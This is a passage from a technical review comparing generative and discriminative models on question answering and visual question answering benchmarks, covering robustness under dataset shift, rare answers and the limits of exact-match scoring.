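A model can also score well on these test sets because it reads better in general. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that its BERT-based model had the best adversarial scores in its comparison largely because it was more accurate on normal data. The model whose score dropped least between normal and adversarial data used WordNet, a database of word meanings.

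GQA had a clearer lead in a less prominent experiment, in which Lewis and Fan trained it on single paragraphs and tested it on whole Wikipedia articles. It scored 71.4% exact match. Weaver, a discriminative model, scored 60.6% when trained on single paragraphs and 67.0% when trained on whole articles. On single paragraphs, GQA led Weaver by less than three points.

This advantage probably has little to do with overfitting. When a discriminative model trains on one paragraph at a time, its scores only have to rank the answers within that paragraph, so they may not be comparable across paragraphs. GQA's scores share a common scale because it always computes the probability of the same question. The result supports the claim that generative models can lose less accuracy under a shift, but not that they do so because they overfit less.

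### What each stage of training contributes

Lewis and Fan also removed parts of GQA to measure how much each contributed. The full model had 76.8% exact matches on the SQuAD development set, compared with 72.3% without the discriminative stage and 64.5% without the generative stage. They conclude that the model learns relationships from generative training it would not learn from the discriminative loss alone.

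The 12-point difference shows that this architecture needs generative training. Discriminative training can still work well with an architecture designed for it, and the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader reached 78.9% that way. The tests are also in-distribution. Training the same three versions on the biased training sets would have shown more directly which stage provides the robustness, but Lewis and Fan do not report that experiment.

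The generative stage mattered much less in a later model trained in the same two stages. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* presents GenNLI, which judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. GenNLI first learns the probability of the hypothesis given the premise and the label, and is then trained discriminatively. Removing the generative stage lowered its accuracy from 82.2% to 80.1% on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and from 62.6% to 60.3% on RTE, a much smaller one.

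GenNLI also provides a more direct test of saturation. Its second stage can use a loss that leaves the right label out of the sum:

−s + log Σ e^s′, summed over the wrong labels only

The gradient on the right label's score is now always −1, however confident the model is. This loss did better than the ordinary one that Lewis and Fan used, scoring 82.2% against 80.7% on SNLI and 62.6% against 60.5% on RTE. But hinge loss, which falls to zero once the right label leads by a fixed margin, also beat the ordinary loss, with 81.1% and 62.2%. Avoiding saturation therefore explains at most part of the improvement. These tests were also in-distribution, so they don't show whether the unsaturated loss would help more under a shift.

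As with naive Bayes, GenNLI's advantage depended on the amount of data. With 100 examples per label, it beat two non-pretrained discriminative models on all five datasets. With the full training sets, at least one of those models beat it on four of the five. When GenNLI was trained on one dataset and tested on another, there was no consistent trend in whether its ability to copy words from the premise helped.

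### CLEVR and the missing test on images

GQA's visual experiment uses CLEVR, which pairs computer-generated images of simple objects with automatically generated questions. A typical question is whether the purple thing has the same shape as the large grey rubber thing. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed CLEVR to test reasoning and kept its biases small so that models could not succeed by guessing from common patterns.

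GQA answered 97.7% of the test questions correctly, against 76.6% for a standard visual question answering model with attention. Two discriminative models with architectures designed for this kind of reasoning did about as well, with FiLM reaching 97.6% and MAC 98.9%. GQA's result shows that a model can reason about images by generating questions, but the test was in-distribution, so Lewis and Fan's evidence for robustness comes entirely from text.

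A shifted version of CLEVR already existed. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) explains that the cubes in that version's training images are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and the cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. At test time, the two shapes swap colours. The model in that paper scored 97.35% with the original colours and 83.50% after the swap, so near-perfect accuracy on CLEVR can fall after even a simple change. Lewis and Fan report no result for GQA on this version.

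### Later comparisons with matched models

Dua, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021) came closest to a controlled repetition in *Generative Context Pair Selection for Multi-hop Question Answering*. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two passages. For example, to find the year a basketball team's university was founded, a system must learn from one passage which university the team represents and find the year in another. A selector first chooses the passages, and a separate model then reads them and answers.

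Dua and colleagues compared a discriminative selector, which classifies pairs of passages given the question, with a generative one, which combines a prior over pairs with the probability of the question given each pair. Both started from the pretrained language model T5-base. The adversarial test adds misleading passages, such as a copy of the university's description with a different name and founding year. Dua and colleagues also built both kinds of selector for individual sentences instead of passages. The table shows how often each selector chose correctly, in per cent.

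| Selector | Original | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, passages | 95.3 | 91.4 | 3.9 |
| Generative, passages | 97.5 | 96.3 | 1.2 |
| Discriminative, sentences | 97.6 | 90.9 | 6.7 |
| Generative, sentences | 90.6 | 89.2 | 1.4 |

The generative selector was better at choosing passages on both tests, and its performance dropped less between them. This is stronger evidence than the original SQuAD comparison because the two selectors share a pretrained network, but they still differ in more than the direction of prediction. The generative selector was also trained to lower the probability of the question given wrong passages, so, like the discriminative selector, it learned partly by contrasting right passages with wrong ones.

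For sentences, the generative selector again had a smaller drop than the discriminative one, but it was less accurate on both tests. Dua and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the much larger number of possible sets of sentences. Comparing the two selectors by generalisation gap alone would favour the one that made more mistakes on the adversarial data.

*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) matches the two approaches even more closely, though for classifying texts rather than answering questions. ("Noisy channel" is an older name for the generative approach, familiar from machine translation.) Both methods use the language model GPT-2. To classify a film review, the direct method compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review, while the channel method compares the probabilities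 of the review after each of those sentences.

One experiment kept GPT-2 fixed and trained only a few vectors placed before the text. With 16 training examples, the channel method averaged 61.7% accuracy over eleven datasets and the direct method 48.4%. The gap was wider in the worst case across different wordings and random samples, at 53.0% against 29.5%. A stronger direct method, which retrained GPT-2's output layer, averaged 57.7%. In a further comparison on four of the datasets, the direct methods did better than the channel method with the full training sets.

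Min and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on another. The channel method did better than the direct methods in nearly all of these tests, especially when both datasets concerned sentiment. It could also predict labels absent from the training examples, which the direct methods could not. This is evidence of better generalisation, but the training sets were again tiny, so the advantage may have come from learning better from few examples rather than from robustness to a shift.

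### The cost of scoring every answer

A generative model has to compute the probability of the question separately for each answer, whereas a discriminative model can score all its answers in one pass. On SQuAD, GQA limits the work by using its prior to choose 250 candidates from all phrases of up to 30 words. This shortlist contains a correct answer for over 98.5% of validation questions. Exact match falls only from 76.8% to 76.2% with 100 candidates, but to 55.7% with ten.

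The problem grows when the model has to choose combinations. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that their selector is unsuitable for large collections. In translation, where the model must build its output word by word, *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020) made noisy-channel models about ten times faster by using a smaller network for the reverse direction and scoring only part of its vocabulary.

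A shortlist saves time but brings back some dependence on the training data. GQA's prior chooses the candidates before the model takes the question into account. If the right answer was rare in training and common at test time, the prior may leave it out, and the question decoder cannot recover it.

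## Visual questions with rare answers: VL-T5, VL-BART and UniVL

Unlike Lewis and Fan's model, answer-generating models do not learn to predict the question. In 2021, several groups compared them with answer-classifying models by building both on the same pretrained network. They looked especially at rare answers, which a classifier's fixed list tends to leave out.

### Two outputs for one network

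The usual answer list for VQAv2 comes from the system that won the 2017 VQA Challenge. In *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017) kept every correct answer that appears more than eight times in the training data, which gave 3,129 answers. About 7% of the training questions have no correct answer on the list, but this has little effect on the standard test. Lengthening the list to 3,793 answers or shortening it to 1,656 changed overall accuracy by about 0.1 points at most, and cutting it to 278 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. A model can therefore do well overall while failing on nearly all rare answers.

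*Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation* (Cho, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduced VL-T5 and VL-BART, which extend the pretrained language models T5 and BART to accept images. An object detector picks out 36 regions of the image, an encoder combines them with the words of the question, and a decoder writes the answer token by token. Cho and colleagues also made an answer-classifying version of each model by adding a small classifier to the decoder's representation of the start of the answer. The classifier gives each of the 3,129 answers its own probability of being correct.

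The two versions minimise different losses:

Answer-generating: −Σ log p(yⱼ | image, question, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer

Answer-classifying: −Σ [sₖ log pₖ + (1 − sₖ) log(1 − pₖ)], summed over the listed answers

Here yⱼ is the jth token of the correct answer, pₖ is the classifier's probability for listed answer k, and sₖ is the credit, between 0 and 1, that answer k would earn. Suppose the correct answer is "fire hydrant". If the decoder gives "fire" a probability of 0.5 and then "hydrant" 0.9, its loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. The classifier has a single probability for the whole phrase. Training raises that probability and lowers the probability of every listed answer that would earn no credit.

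The comparison is closely but not perfectly matched. Pretraining included 2.5 million visual questions from three datasets, which the models learned to answer in text. So the decoder had already been trained on the task before the final round of training, while the classifier was new.

### Listed and unlisted answers

Cho and colleagues divided 26,280 test questions into 24,722 whose best-scoring answer was on the list and 1,558, about 6%, whose best-scoring answer was not. They call these groups "in-domain" and "out-of-domain", but both come from the same dataset as the training questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent. UNITER, an earlier answer-classifying model, was pretrained on 4 million images, compared with 180,000 for the other two.

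| Model | Listed | Unlisted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, classifying | 74.4 | 10.0 | 70.5 |
| VL-T5, classifying | 70.2 | 7.1 | 66.4 |
| VL-T5, generating | 71.4 | 13.1 | 67.9 |
| VL-BART, classifying | 69.4 | 7.0 | 65.7 |
| VL-BART, generating | 72.1 | 13.2 | 68.6 |

On unlisted answers, generating raised accuracy by 6.0 points for VL-T5 and 6.2 for VL-BART.

A classifier can score above zero on questions whose best answer it cannot give, because Cho and colleagues award partial credit. The ten annotators often disagreed, and an answer gets 0.3 points for each annotator who gave it. Suppose five people say "macaroni salad", two say "pasta" and three say other things. If "macaroni salad" is not on the classifier's list, the question counts as unlisted, but a classifier that answers "pasta" still gets 0.6. A classifier would average 7.1% if it scored 0.3 on about a quarter of the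 questions and zero on the rest.

The answer-generating models can also earn partial credit this way, so VL-T5's score of 13.1% does not mean that it wrote the best answer 13.1% of the time. UNITER scored 10.0% even though it cannot give an unlisted answer.

Rare answers also contributed little to the overall improvement. Questions whose answers are not on the classifier's list make up only 6% of the total, so a gain of 6.0 points on them adds about 0.4 points to VL-T5's overall accuracy. The other 1.1 points came from listed answers, which the classifier could have given. The length of the list cannot explain those 1.1 points, but the decoder's earlier training might.

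### Larger models and held-out answers

*SimVLM* (2021) used the same split with a model pretrained on image-text pairs from the web and on plain text, so its decoder had no such training. This time, at each of three model sizes, the classifier was ahead by about one point on listed answers and by 0.1 or 0.2 points overall. The answer-generating version was ahead by 9 to 13 points on unlisted answers.

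A second experiment removed some common answers from training. The models were trained only on questions whose best answer was among 2,085 chosen at random from the 3,129 listed answers, then tested on the whole validation set. The last two columns show the results for questions whose best answer was among the 2,085 and for the remaining questions.

| Model | Listed | Unlisted | Selected | Held out |
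|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, classifying | 79.0 | 16.7 | 78.4 | 10.3 |
| Base size, generating | 78.3 | 25.8 | 77.1 | 27.1 |
| Huge size, classifying | 81.0 | 17.5 | 80.2 | 11.1 |
| Huge size, generating | 79.9 | 30.3 | 79.1 | 28.8 |

The held-out answers include many ordinary ones, so the generator's advantage is not limited to obscure words. The generator must have learned much of what it needed to produce these answers in pretraining, because they were never the best answer to a training question. Even so, the base-size generator scored 50 points lower on held-out answers than on selected ones. Some of that drop may come from exact matching. *SimVLM* notes that this method can reject appropriate answers, and a model that has never trained on an answer is more likely to phrase it differently from the annotators.

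### Adding the missing answers to the list

In all these comparisons, the classifier could not produce the best answer to an unlisted question. *Unified Multimodal Pre-training and Prompt-based Tuning for Vision-Language Understanding and Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) removed this handicap by adding the answers to the unlisted test questions to the classifier's list and training it on the longer list.

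Their model, UniVL, adds a blank after the question, predicts the missing token, and repeats this with a new blank until it predicts the end of the answer. A prompt between the question and the blank signals that an answer should follow. Liu and colleagues tried two prompts, the word "Answer:" and a set of 16 vectors learned during training. UniVL's pretraining used only captioned images and included no question answering.

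| UniVL version | Listed | Unlisted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying, with the longer list | 70.8 | 3.7 | 69.4 |
| Generating, plain-language prompt | 68.4 | 13.9 | 67.3 |
| Generating, learned prompt | 72.1 | 15.1 | 71.0 |

The classifier scored only 3.7% on questions whose answers had previously been missing from its list, even though the list now included them. Both generative versions did much better. Liu and colleagues conclude that generation works better in both categories, but this is true only with the learned prompt. With the plain-language prompt, UniVL did worse than the classifier on listed answers and overall.

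These scores are not directly comparable with those of VL-T5, because Liu and colleagues also used 26,280 questions but counted only 530 as unlisted, about a third as many. They describe these as questions an ordinary classifier cannot answer, so they may have left out questions on which a listed answer would earn partial credit. With so few questions, the learned prompt's lead of 11.4 points is about 60 more correct answers.

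### Why a place on the list is not enough

The control shows that answers missing from the classifier's list do not fully explain the difference between the two models, but the comparison is still unequal. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added answers had too few training examples for the classifier to learn them.

The way a classifier scores its answers makes this plausible. As Teney and colleagues explain, each answer has its own row of weights, and its score depends on how well that row matches the network's representation of the image and question. Under the classifying loss above, each training question changes the score of answer k in proportion to sₖ − pₖ. If an answer gets credit on three training questions, those three push its score up and hundreds of thousands of others push it down. If it never occurs in training, every question pushes its score down. Adding such an answer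 to the list gives it a row of weights but no examples to learn them from.

A decoder has weights for tokens instead of whole answers. *SimVLM*, for example, generated "wood carving", which is not on the answer list. A model can learn "wood" and "carving" from captions and other answers, so it needs few or no examples of the full phrase. Agrawal and colleagues likewise observe that a decoder can produce any word whose tokens occurred in pretraining.

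VL-T5 also has the advantage of using the same vectors to read and write words, which should help when the question contains the answer. In a classifier with newly trained weights, nothing connects a word in the question with the same word on its list of answers. One of Liu and colleagues' examples asks whether the yarn in a bowl is real or carved. The classifier answered "real", while UniVL with the learned prompt correctly answered "carved".

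If the benefit comes from shared words, a model should be able to get it without generating text. Hu, Chao and Sha (2018) had already built such a model in *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering*. It computes a vector for each answer from the vectors of its words and chooses the answer whose vector best matches the image and question. "Jogging" therefore starts out close to "running", whereas an ordinary classifier treats them as unrelated. They trained both kinds of model on VQAv2 and tested them on Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question. When at least one option had occurred in training, the two models scored 60.7% and 59.8%. When none had, the word-based model scored 58.5% and the classifier scored 25.0%, the chance level.

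In *Open-vocabulary Video Question Answering*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect with questions about videos. They replaced the classifier in a model called FrozenBiLM with one that compares the video and question with a vector for each answer. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 0 to 13.7% on answers absent from training, and from 18.9% to 20.3% on answers with one to ten training examples. Using related words to adjust the answer vectors raised these figures to 16.1% and 21.6%. The benefit was much smaller with All-in-one, another video model, where replacing the classifier in the same way raised accuracy on unseen answers only from 0 to 0.4%.

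Word vectors can also make a classifier worse at recognising some answers. When Teney and colleagues used word vectors and photographs to set the starting weights for each answer, overall accuracy improved slightly. Accuracy changed most for answers with few training examples, and it fell for some of them.

UniVL compares classification and generation on a single network, though for a different task. In visual entailment, a model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A new classifier scored 78.1% and free generation with the learned prompt 78.0%. When Liu and colleagues used the same prompt but allowed the model to choose only among the three label words, it scored 80.0%. Reusing the pretrained word weights therefore helped, but letting the model write other words did not. Since all three labels are common, this does not show how much those weights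 help with rare answers. A closer test would build the answer vectors in UniVL's classifier from word pieces and compare that classifier with the generator on the 530 unlisted questions.

### Flexible output and overfitting

Reusing pretrained weights can also produce a small-sample advantage like the one Ng and Jordan found for naive Bayes. With 22,000 training examples, UniVL with the plain-language prompt scored 11.9% on listed answers and the classifier scored 5.6%. With 88,000, the scores were 18.3% and 15.4%, and with the full training data the classifier was ahead. Both versions learn to predict the answer from the image and question, so the change in which one leads does not come from modelling the input.

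The results on rare answers are weak evidence that answer-generating models overfit less. A classifier can fail on an answer because it has seen too few examples of it, without having learned a false pattern. Showing a difference in overfitting would require comparing accuracy on training and test questions, or testing the models where a shortcut fails, and the comparison of listed and unlisted questions does neither.

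A model that writes its output as text can still overfit. Cho and colleagues also trained their models to read a phrase and write the number of the image region containing the object it describes. VL-T5 was right 71.3% of the time and VL-BART only 22.4%. VL-BART's accuracy was high on the training data but low on the validation data, and Cho and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the positions of the training objects.

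The split also tests only unusual answers, since the images and wording of the unlisted questions come from the same collection as the training data. *SimVLM*'s held-out answers are a stronger test because they change which answers occur in training, but the images and questions still come from that collection. A new dataset can change the images, questions and answers at once, and a list made for the old dataset may leave out far more than 6% of the best answers in the new one, as Agrawal and colleagues found.

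## Training on one visual question dataset and testing on another: ViLBERT and ALBEF

Agrawal and colleagues trained visual question answering models on one dataset and tested them on others. They built two versions of each model, one that classifies answers and one that generates them, so their results are direct evidence on whether "generative" models lose less accuracy when the dataset changes. But both versions are discriminative by the classical definition.

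VQAv2, the standard test, had become less informative by then. In March 2023 the best model on it, PaLI, scored 84.3%. Agrawal and colleagues asked whether models like PaLI were learning to answer questions about images in general or only those in VQAv2.

### Two models, each with two outputs

The experiments cover two widely used models, ViLBERT and ALBEF. ViLBERT, from 2019, processes the image and the question in separate networks that exchange information at several layers. It depends on an object detector to pick out regions of the image.

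ALBEF does not use an object detector. It has a 12-layer network for the image, a six-layer network for the text, and a six-layer multimodal encoder that combines the two (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Align before Fuse*). Before it trains on any questions, ALBEF goes through multimodal pretraining on images with captions. In this stage it learns to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, fill in words missing from a caption, and judge whether a caption belongs to an image. The smaller version of ALBEF was pretrained on 4 million images and the larger version on 14.1 million.

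The versions that classify answers take their answer lists from the dataset they train on, and the versions that generate answers add a decoder. ALBEF's decoder adds six layers, which start with a copy of the multimodal encoder's pretrained weights, whereas a new classification layer has no pretrained weights to copy. ALBEF's two versions therefore differ in size and initial weights as well as in the form of their answers.

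### Four datasets

The datasets differ in who took the photographs, who wrote the questions and how many people answered them.

| Dataset | Images | Questions | Reference answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Everyday scenes from the COCO collection | Written by people | Ten | "What is the color of the hydrant?" Orange, yellow |
| GQA | Everyday scenes from Visual Genome | Generated by a program from a list of the objects in the image and their relations | One | "What is the large container made of?" Cardboard |
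| Visual Genome | Everyday scenes, many of them also in COCO | Written by people, with no yes/no questions | One | "What are these zebras doing?" Eating |
| VizWiz | Phone photographs taken by blind people | Spoken by the person who took the photograph | Ten | "Please fully describe what you see in this image, thank you." Birdcage cleaning supplies, unanswerable |

The datasets differ in phrasing and in the answers they require, as well as in difficulty. Over a third of the answers in VQAv2 are "yes" or "no", which a model trained on Visual Genome has had little or no practice giving. A model trained on GQA has learned from regularly phrased questions generated by a program, but the questions in VizWiz are requests that people spoke into a phone. Many VizWiz questions also cannot be answered from the photograph, often because it is blurred or misses the object. The correct response is then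 "unanswerable", which training on the other datasets does not teach a model to give.

GQA and Visual Genome also have stricter marking, because a correct answer has only one reference to match.

### Calculating the gap

Four training sets and four test sets give 16 combinations, and in 12 of them the training and test questions come from different datasets. Agrawal and colleagues ran all 16 for both models and both kinds of output, with and without multimodal pretraining, for a total of 128 experiments.

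The generalisation gap is how much a model's accuracy on a fixed test set drops when it is trained on a different dataset. ALBEF's decoder scored 72.1% on VQAv2 after training on VQAv2, and 50.3% after training on GQA. The gap is 21.8 points, or about 30% of the accuracy it had when trained on VQAv2.

Keeping the test set fixed separates the effect of the shift from differences between the tests. Following a single trained model from its own dataset to a new one would mix the two. For example, a model trained on VQAv2 could score lower on Visual Genome simply because Visual Genome accepts only one answer.

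The training sets still differ in size. VizWiz has around 20,000 training questions, compared with about 444,000 in VQAv2. If a model trained on VizWiz does badly on VQAv2, that may be partly because it had so few training examples of any kind. This affects both the classifier and the decoder, but not necessarily equally, since earlier comparisons found that the amount of training data can change which of two models performs better.

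The gap also depends on how closely the two datasets are related. *MedProb* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of vision-language models and tested them across medical datasets, using questions with two possible answers. With one of these models, InternVL3-1B, a classifier trained on one set of radiology questions, VQA-RAD, scored 75.18% on another, SLAKE. A classifier trained on pathology questions scored 57.35% on SLAKE, where guessing would give 50%. Prompting the model for an answer, without training a classifier, gave 78.31%. An average over several training sets would hide most of this variation.

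Both ViLBERT and ALBEF generalised poorly. Agrawal and colleagues compared the performance gaps between datasets for the generative and discriminative versions of each model, and concluded that "in most cases" the generative versions were less susceptible to the shift.

### What the answer list rules out

One explanation for the decoders' smaller gaps is that a classifier's answer list may lack many of the answers a new dataset needs. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the highest score a classifier could get if it always chose the best answer on its list. For a classifier trained on GQA and tested on Visual Genome, that score is 44.8%. Visual Genome has one reference answer per question, so the GQA list lacks the correct answer to 55.2% of the Visual Genome questions. In the rare-answer experiments with VL-T5, the list lacked the best answer to only 6% of the questions.

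A low ceiling can create a large gap by itself. Suppose a classifier's answer list from Visual Genome covered 75% of the Visual Genome test questions, and the classifier got half of those right. It would score 37.5%. A classifier trained on GQA, with a ceiling of 44.8%, would score only 22.4% if it also got half of the questions it could answer right. The gap would be 15.1 points, even if the second classifier was as good as the first at interpreting images and questions.

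A decoder has no such ceiling, but this helps only if it can produce the missing answers. A GQA-trained decoder that was right on half of the 44.8% and none of the rest would also score 22.4%. If it got a tenth of the rest right too, it would score 27.9%.

### Only the answers that both datasets share

Agrawal and colleagues also report results restricted to answers that appear in both the training and test datasets. The classifier can output the correct answer to every one of these questions, which removes its disadvantage. If the decoder is more robust for some other reason, its gap should still be smaller.

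They report the accuracies but do not count how often each version did better. The provisional count below is based on their figures and needs rechecking.

| | ViLBERT | ALBEF | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder has the smaller gap | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 13 of 24 |
| Decoder is more accurate out of distribution | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 24 |

On the first measure, the decoder wins 13 of 24 comparisons, which is almost no advantage. If each comparison were a coin toss, it would win at least 13 about 42% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because the same few trained models appear in many of them, so 13 wins are weaker evidence than they would be in 24 separate experiments.

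The second row is much less even. ALBEF's decoder was nearly always more accurate than its classifier on an unfamiliar dataset, and ViLBERT's decoder almost never was. The gap conceals this difference, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Write I for in-distribution accuracy and O for out-of-distribution accuracy on the same questions. The decoder's gap minus the classifier's gap is

(I_decoder − O_decoder) − (I_classifier − O_classifier) = (I_decoder − I_classifier) − (O_decoder − O_classifier)

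The decoder therefore has the smaller gap whenever its lead over the classifier is larger out of distribution than in distribution. This lead can be negative, so the decoder can have the smaller gap and still be less accurate on both kinds of data. For example, if it is 5 points behind the classifier in distribution and 2 points behind out of distribution, its gap is 3 points smaller.

ViLBERT's decoder had the smaller gap in six comparisons but higher out-of-distribution accuracy in only one. So in at least five of the six, the gap was smaller only because the decoder did worse when trained on the matching dataset.

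ALBEF shows the opposite problem. Its decoder was more accurate out of distribution in 11 comparisons but had the smaller gap in seven. In at least four comparisons, it did better on the unfamiliar data without having a smaller gap, because its lead on the familiar data was at least as large.

A model that is more accurate both in and out of distribution isn't necessarily more robust. In their work on generative classifiers, Li and colleagues distinguish models that are more accurate on both but lie on the same trend line as discriminative models from models that lie above that line, which show effective robustness. ALBEF's decoder could be either kind. Testing this would require training many classifiers of varying quality, plotting their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy, and checking whether the decoder lies above the line.

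### Ranking a list instead of writing freely

The shared-answer comparison removes the classifier's handicap. Another option is to make the decoder choose its answer from a list instead of generating it freely.

*Align before Fuse* restricts ALBEF's decoder to 3,192 candidate answers, to make the comparison with answer-classifying models fair, and takes the most probable candidate as the answer. Suppose a decoder gives "kitchen counter" a probability of 0.35 and "kitchen" 0.30. It would answer "kitchen counter" if it could write freely, but "kitchen" if the list contains "kitchen" and not "kitchen counter".

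Agrawal and colleagues found that ranking answers and generating them freely gave about the same scores. The meaning of this result depends on which answers they ranked, which they describe only as "in-domain candidate answers". For a model trained on GQA and tested on Visual Genome, these could be the frequent answers of either dataset.

If the candidate answers came from the test dataset, ranking them would rule out every answer that is common in GQA but absent from Visual Genome, and would push the decoder towards the phrasing that exact-match scoring requires. The out-of-distribution scores would probably rise noticeably. They barely moved, which suggests that the candidates came from the training dataset.

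On that reading, the ranked decoder has the same maximum possible score as the classifier and still does as well as the free decoder. The free decoder must then have earned very little credit for answers outside its training list. This is plausible because, although it can write anything, the final round of training teaches it to write the answers in its training set. It may also have written reasonable new answers that didn't match the reference exactly.

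ALBEF's decoder remains more accurate than the classifier on questions that both can answer, and restricting it to a fixed list of answers lowers its accuracy only slightly. Its advantage on unfamiliar data therefore does not come mainly from being able to give a wider range of answers. The six extra layers and their pretrained weights are a likelier source. ViLBERT's generative version has hardly any such advantage, at least when answers are scored automatically.

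### The effect of multimodal pretraining

Agrawal and colleagues ran each experiment with and without multimodal pretraining, which makes it possible to test part of this explanation. They found that pretraining improved out-of-distribution accuracy in most cases, and that it helped the answer-generating versions more than the answer-classifying ones.

That fits the explanation the rare-answer experiments suggested, that a decoder can reuse words it learned in pretraining while a new classifier has to learn each answer from the training questions.

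Some of the decoder's advantage may therefore come from using pretraining better. This is a good practical reason to prefer decoders, since nearly all current systems start from pretrained networks, but it is weaker evidence that decoders overfit less.

The details of pretraining also matter on familiar data. *Align before Fuse* tested ALBEF on VQA questions that matched its training data. The model scored 71.40% after pretraining on 4 million images by filling in words and matching captions. Also training it to give images and their captions similar vectors raised the score to 73.29%, and the complete method reached 74.54%. With 14 million images, the score was 75.84%. Pretraining can therefore change the score of either version of a model by a few points, which is enough to decide many close comparisons between them.

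Pretraining helped least when models trained on other datasets were tested on VizWiz. ALBEF's pretraining images include COCO and Visual Genome, which supply the photographs for the other three datasets. When ALBEF is trained on GQA and tested on VQAv2, the questions and answers are therefore unfamiliar, but it has already been trained on similar photographs. Only VizWiz, with its badly framed phone pictures, tests the model on new kinds of images. VizWiz is also harder because many of its questions are unanswerable, and captions don't train a model to recognise when a photograph doesn't contain the answer.

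Differences in the questions can also cause problems. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a later benchmark, sorts shifts by whether they affect the images, the questions or both. It found that fine-tuning, the final round of training on a question dataset, makes a model's combined representation of image and question more sensitive to changes in the questions. More robust training methods weakened the link between shifts in one kind of input and shifts in the combined representation. This suggests that the wording of GQA's generated questions could reduce a model's accuracy on other datasets, whether it classifies its answers or writes them.

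### When people mark the answers

All these comparisons rely on exact matching, which may affect the two versions differently. Agrawal and colleagues therefore had people mark the answers of ViLBERT's classifier and decoder on 10,000 questions from each test set, except for VizWiz, where they used 1,440. Five people judged each answer, and it counted as correct only if at least four accepted it.

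The raters saw the image, the question and the model's answer, but not the reference answers, so they could accept a correct answer that none of the original annotators had given. The scores are fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 1 point either way for 10,000 questions and about 2.6 points for 1,440.

Human marking raised scores most out of distribution, and it raised the decoder's scores more than the classifier's. With human marking, ViLBERT's decoder was more accurate than its classifier on every test set, whereas with exact matching and shared answers it had been more accurate in only one of twelve out-of-distribution comparisons.

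One likely reason is that the two versions phrase their answers differently. A classifier chooses from frequent answers, which are mostly short and conventional, so its correct answers are likely to match the annotators' wording. A decoder can produce a correct answer in a less common form and score nothing. The difference should be greatest on a new dataset, because the model has not learned its usual phrasing.

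However, this comparison is flawed because the classifier that the raters marked came from a different codebase from the decoder, so the two may differ in ways unrelated to how they answer. Even two implementations of the same model can score quite differently. On GQA, ViLBERT's classifier scored 66.78% in the official version and 61.51% in a reimplementation.

This casts doubt on the size of the decoder's lead, and perhaps on whether it led at all. It matters less for the finding that the decoder gained more from human marking, because that finding compares two scores for the same answers.

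A stricter test would keep the network, the data and the training settings the same and change only the output. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) did this for rating how positive or negative a speaker in a video clip is. The model either wrote its rating as text or produced it through a small numerical output layer. The numerical layer had an average error of 0.667, less than half that of the written ratings, and about 2.8% of the written outputs could not be read as a rating. The result does not carry over to visual questions, because the test data matched the training data and free text is poorly suited to giving a number on a scale. It does show that writing the answer can be the worse choice even when the network is the same.

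### How exact matching goes wrong

Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined 400 model answers that exact matching rejected but at least four of five people accepted. Each answer matched at most one of ten reference answers or, if the question had only one reference answer, did not match it. Their raters used the same web interface as those in the cross-dataset experiment.

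The most common cause, in 34.25% of cases, was that the question had several good answers. Asked what some sticks are for, people might say "balance", "pushing" or "skating". In 27.75%, the answer was more or less detailed than the reference, such as "on the right" instead of "right". Synonyms accounted for 21%, and another 18% involved questions that were too broad or answers that were too generic. (Some cases belong to more than one category.)

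Most, but not all, of these answers are correct and deserved credit. One generic answer was "many", in reply to a question about how many sheep there were. A rater who sees only the image and the question may accept that, although it doesn't give a number. Mañas and colleagues also judged that the raters were wrong in 8.25% of the cases. If a decoder tends to give vague answers, human marking could slightly overstate its accuracy. All the models in this study write their answers as text, so the study doesn't show how often the same thing happens with classifiers.

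Human marking is also expensive, which is a reason to look for something cheaper that could cover every pair of datasets. Measures of how similar two texts are turned out to be no solution, because they agreed with human raters even less well than exact matching did. Mañas and colleagues did better by giving a language model the question, the reference answers and the new answer, and asking it to explain its judgement and then give a rating from 1 to 3. The score is

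s = (rating − 1) / 2

so an ambiguous or incomplete answer can get half marks. The language model does not need to see the image, and adding a description of it made no significant difference. Over several models and datasets, these scores agreed better with people's judgements than any of the alternatives did. With this method, someone could repeat all the comparisons between classifiers and decoders without penalising either for its choice of words.

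Agrawal and colleagues still found gaps of between 2.2 and 20.6 points for ViLBERT's decoder after human marking, so better marking would not remove all the harm from the shift. They attributed part of the remaining problem to poor reasoning and part to overfitting, including a reliance on answer priors. They also tested this reliance with VQA-CP.

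## Changed answer frequencies: the VQA-CP test

VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors) rearranges the questions of an existing dataset so that the common answers in training are no longer the common ones in the test. A model that has learned to answer "white" whenever a question mentions colour does well on an ordinary test and badly on this one.

### How the split works

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* describes the procedure. VQA-CP v2, the version now in general use, takes about 658,000 questions from the training and validation sets of VQAv2. A program groups questions that have the same correct answer and the same type, defined by opening words such as "What color is the". For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same group if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into another. The program then assigns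 each whole group to either the training set or the test set, until the test set holds about a third of the data.

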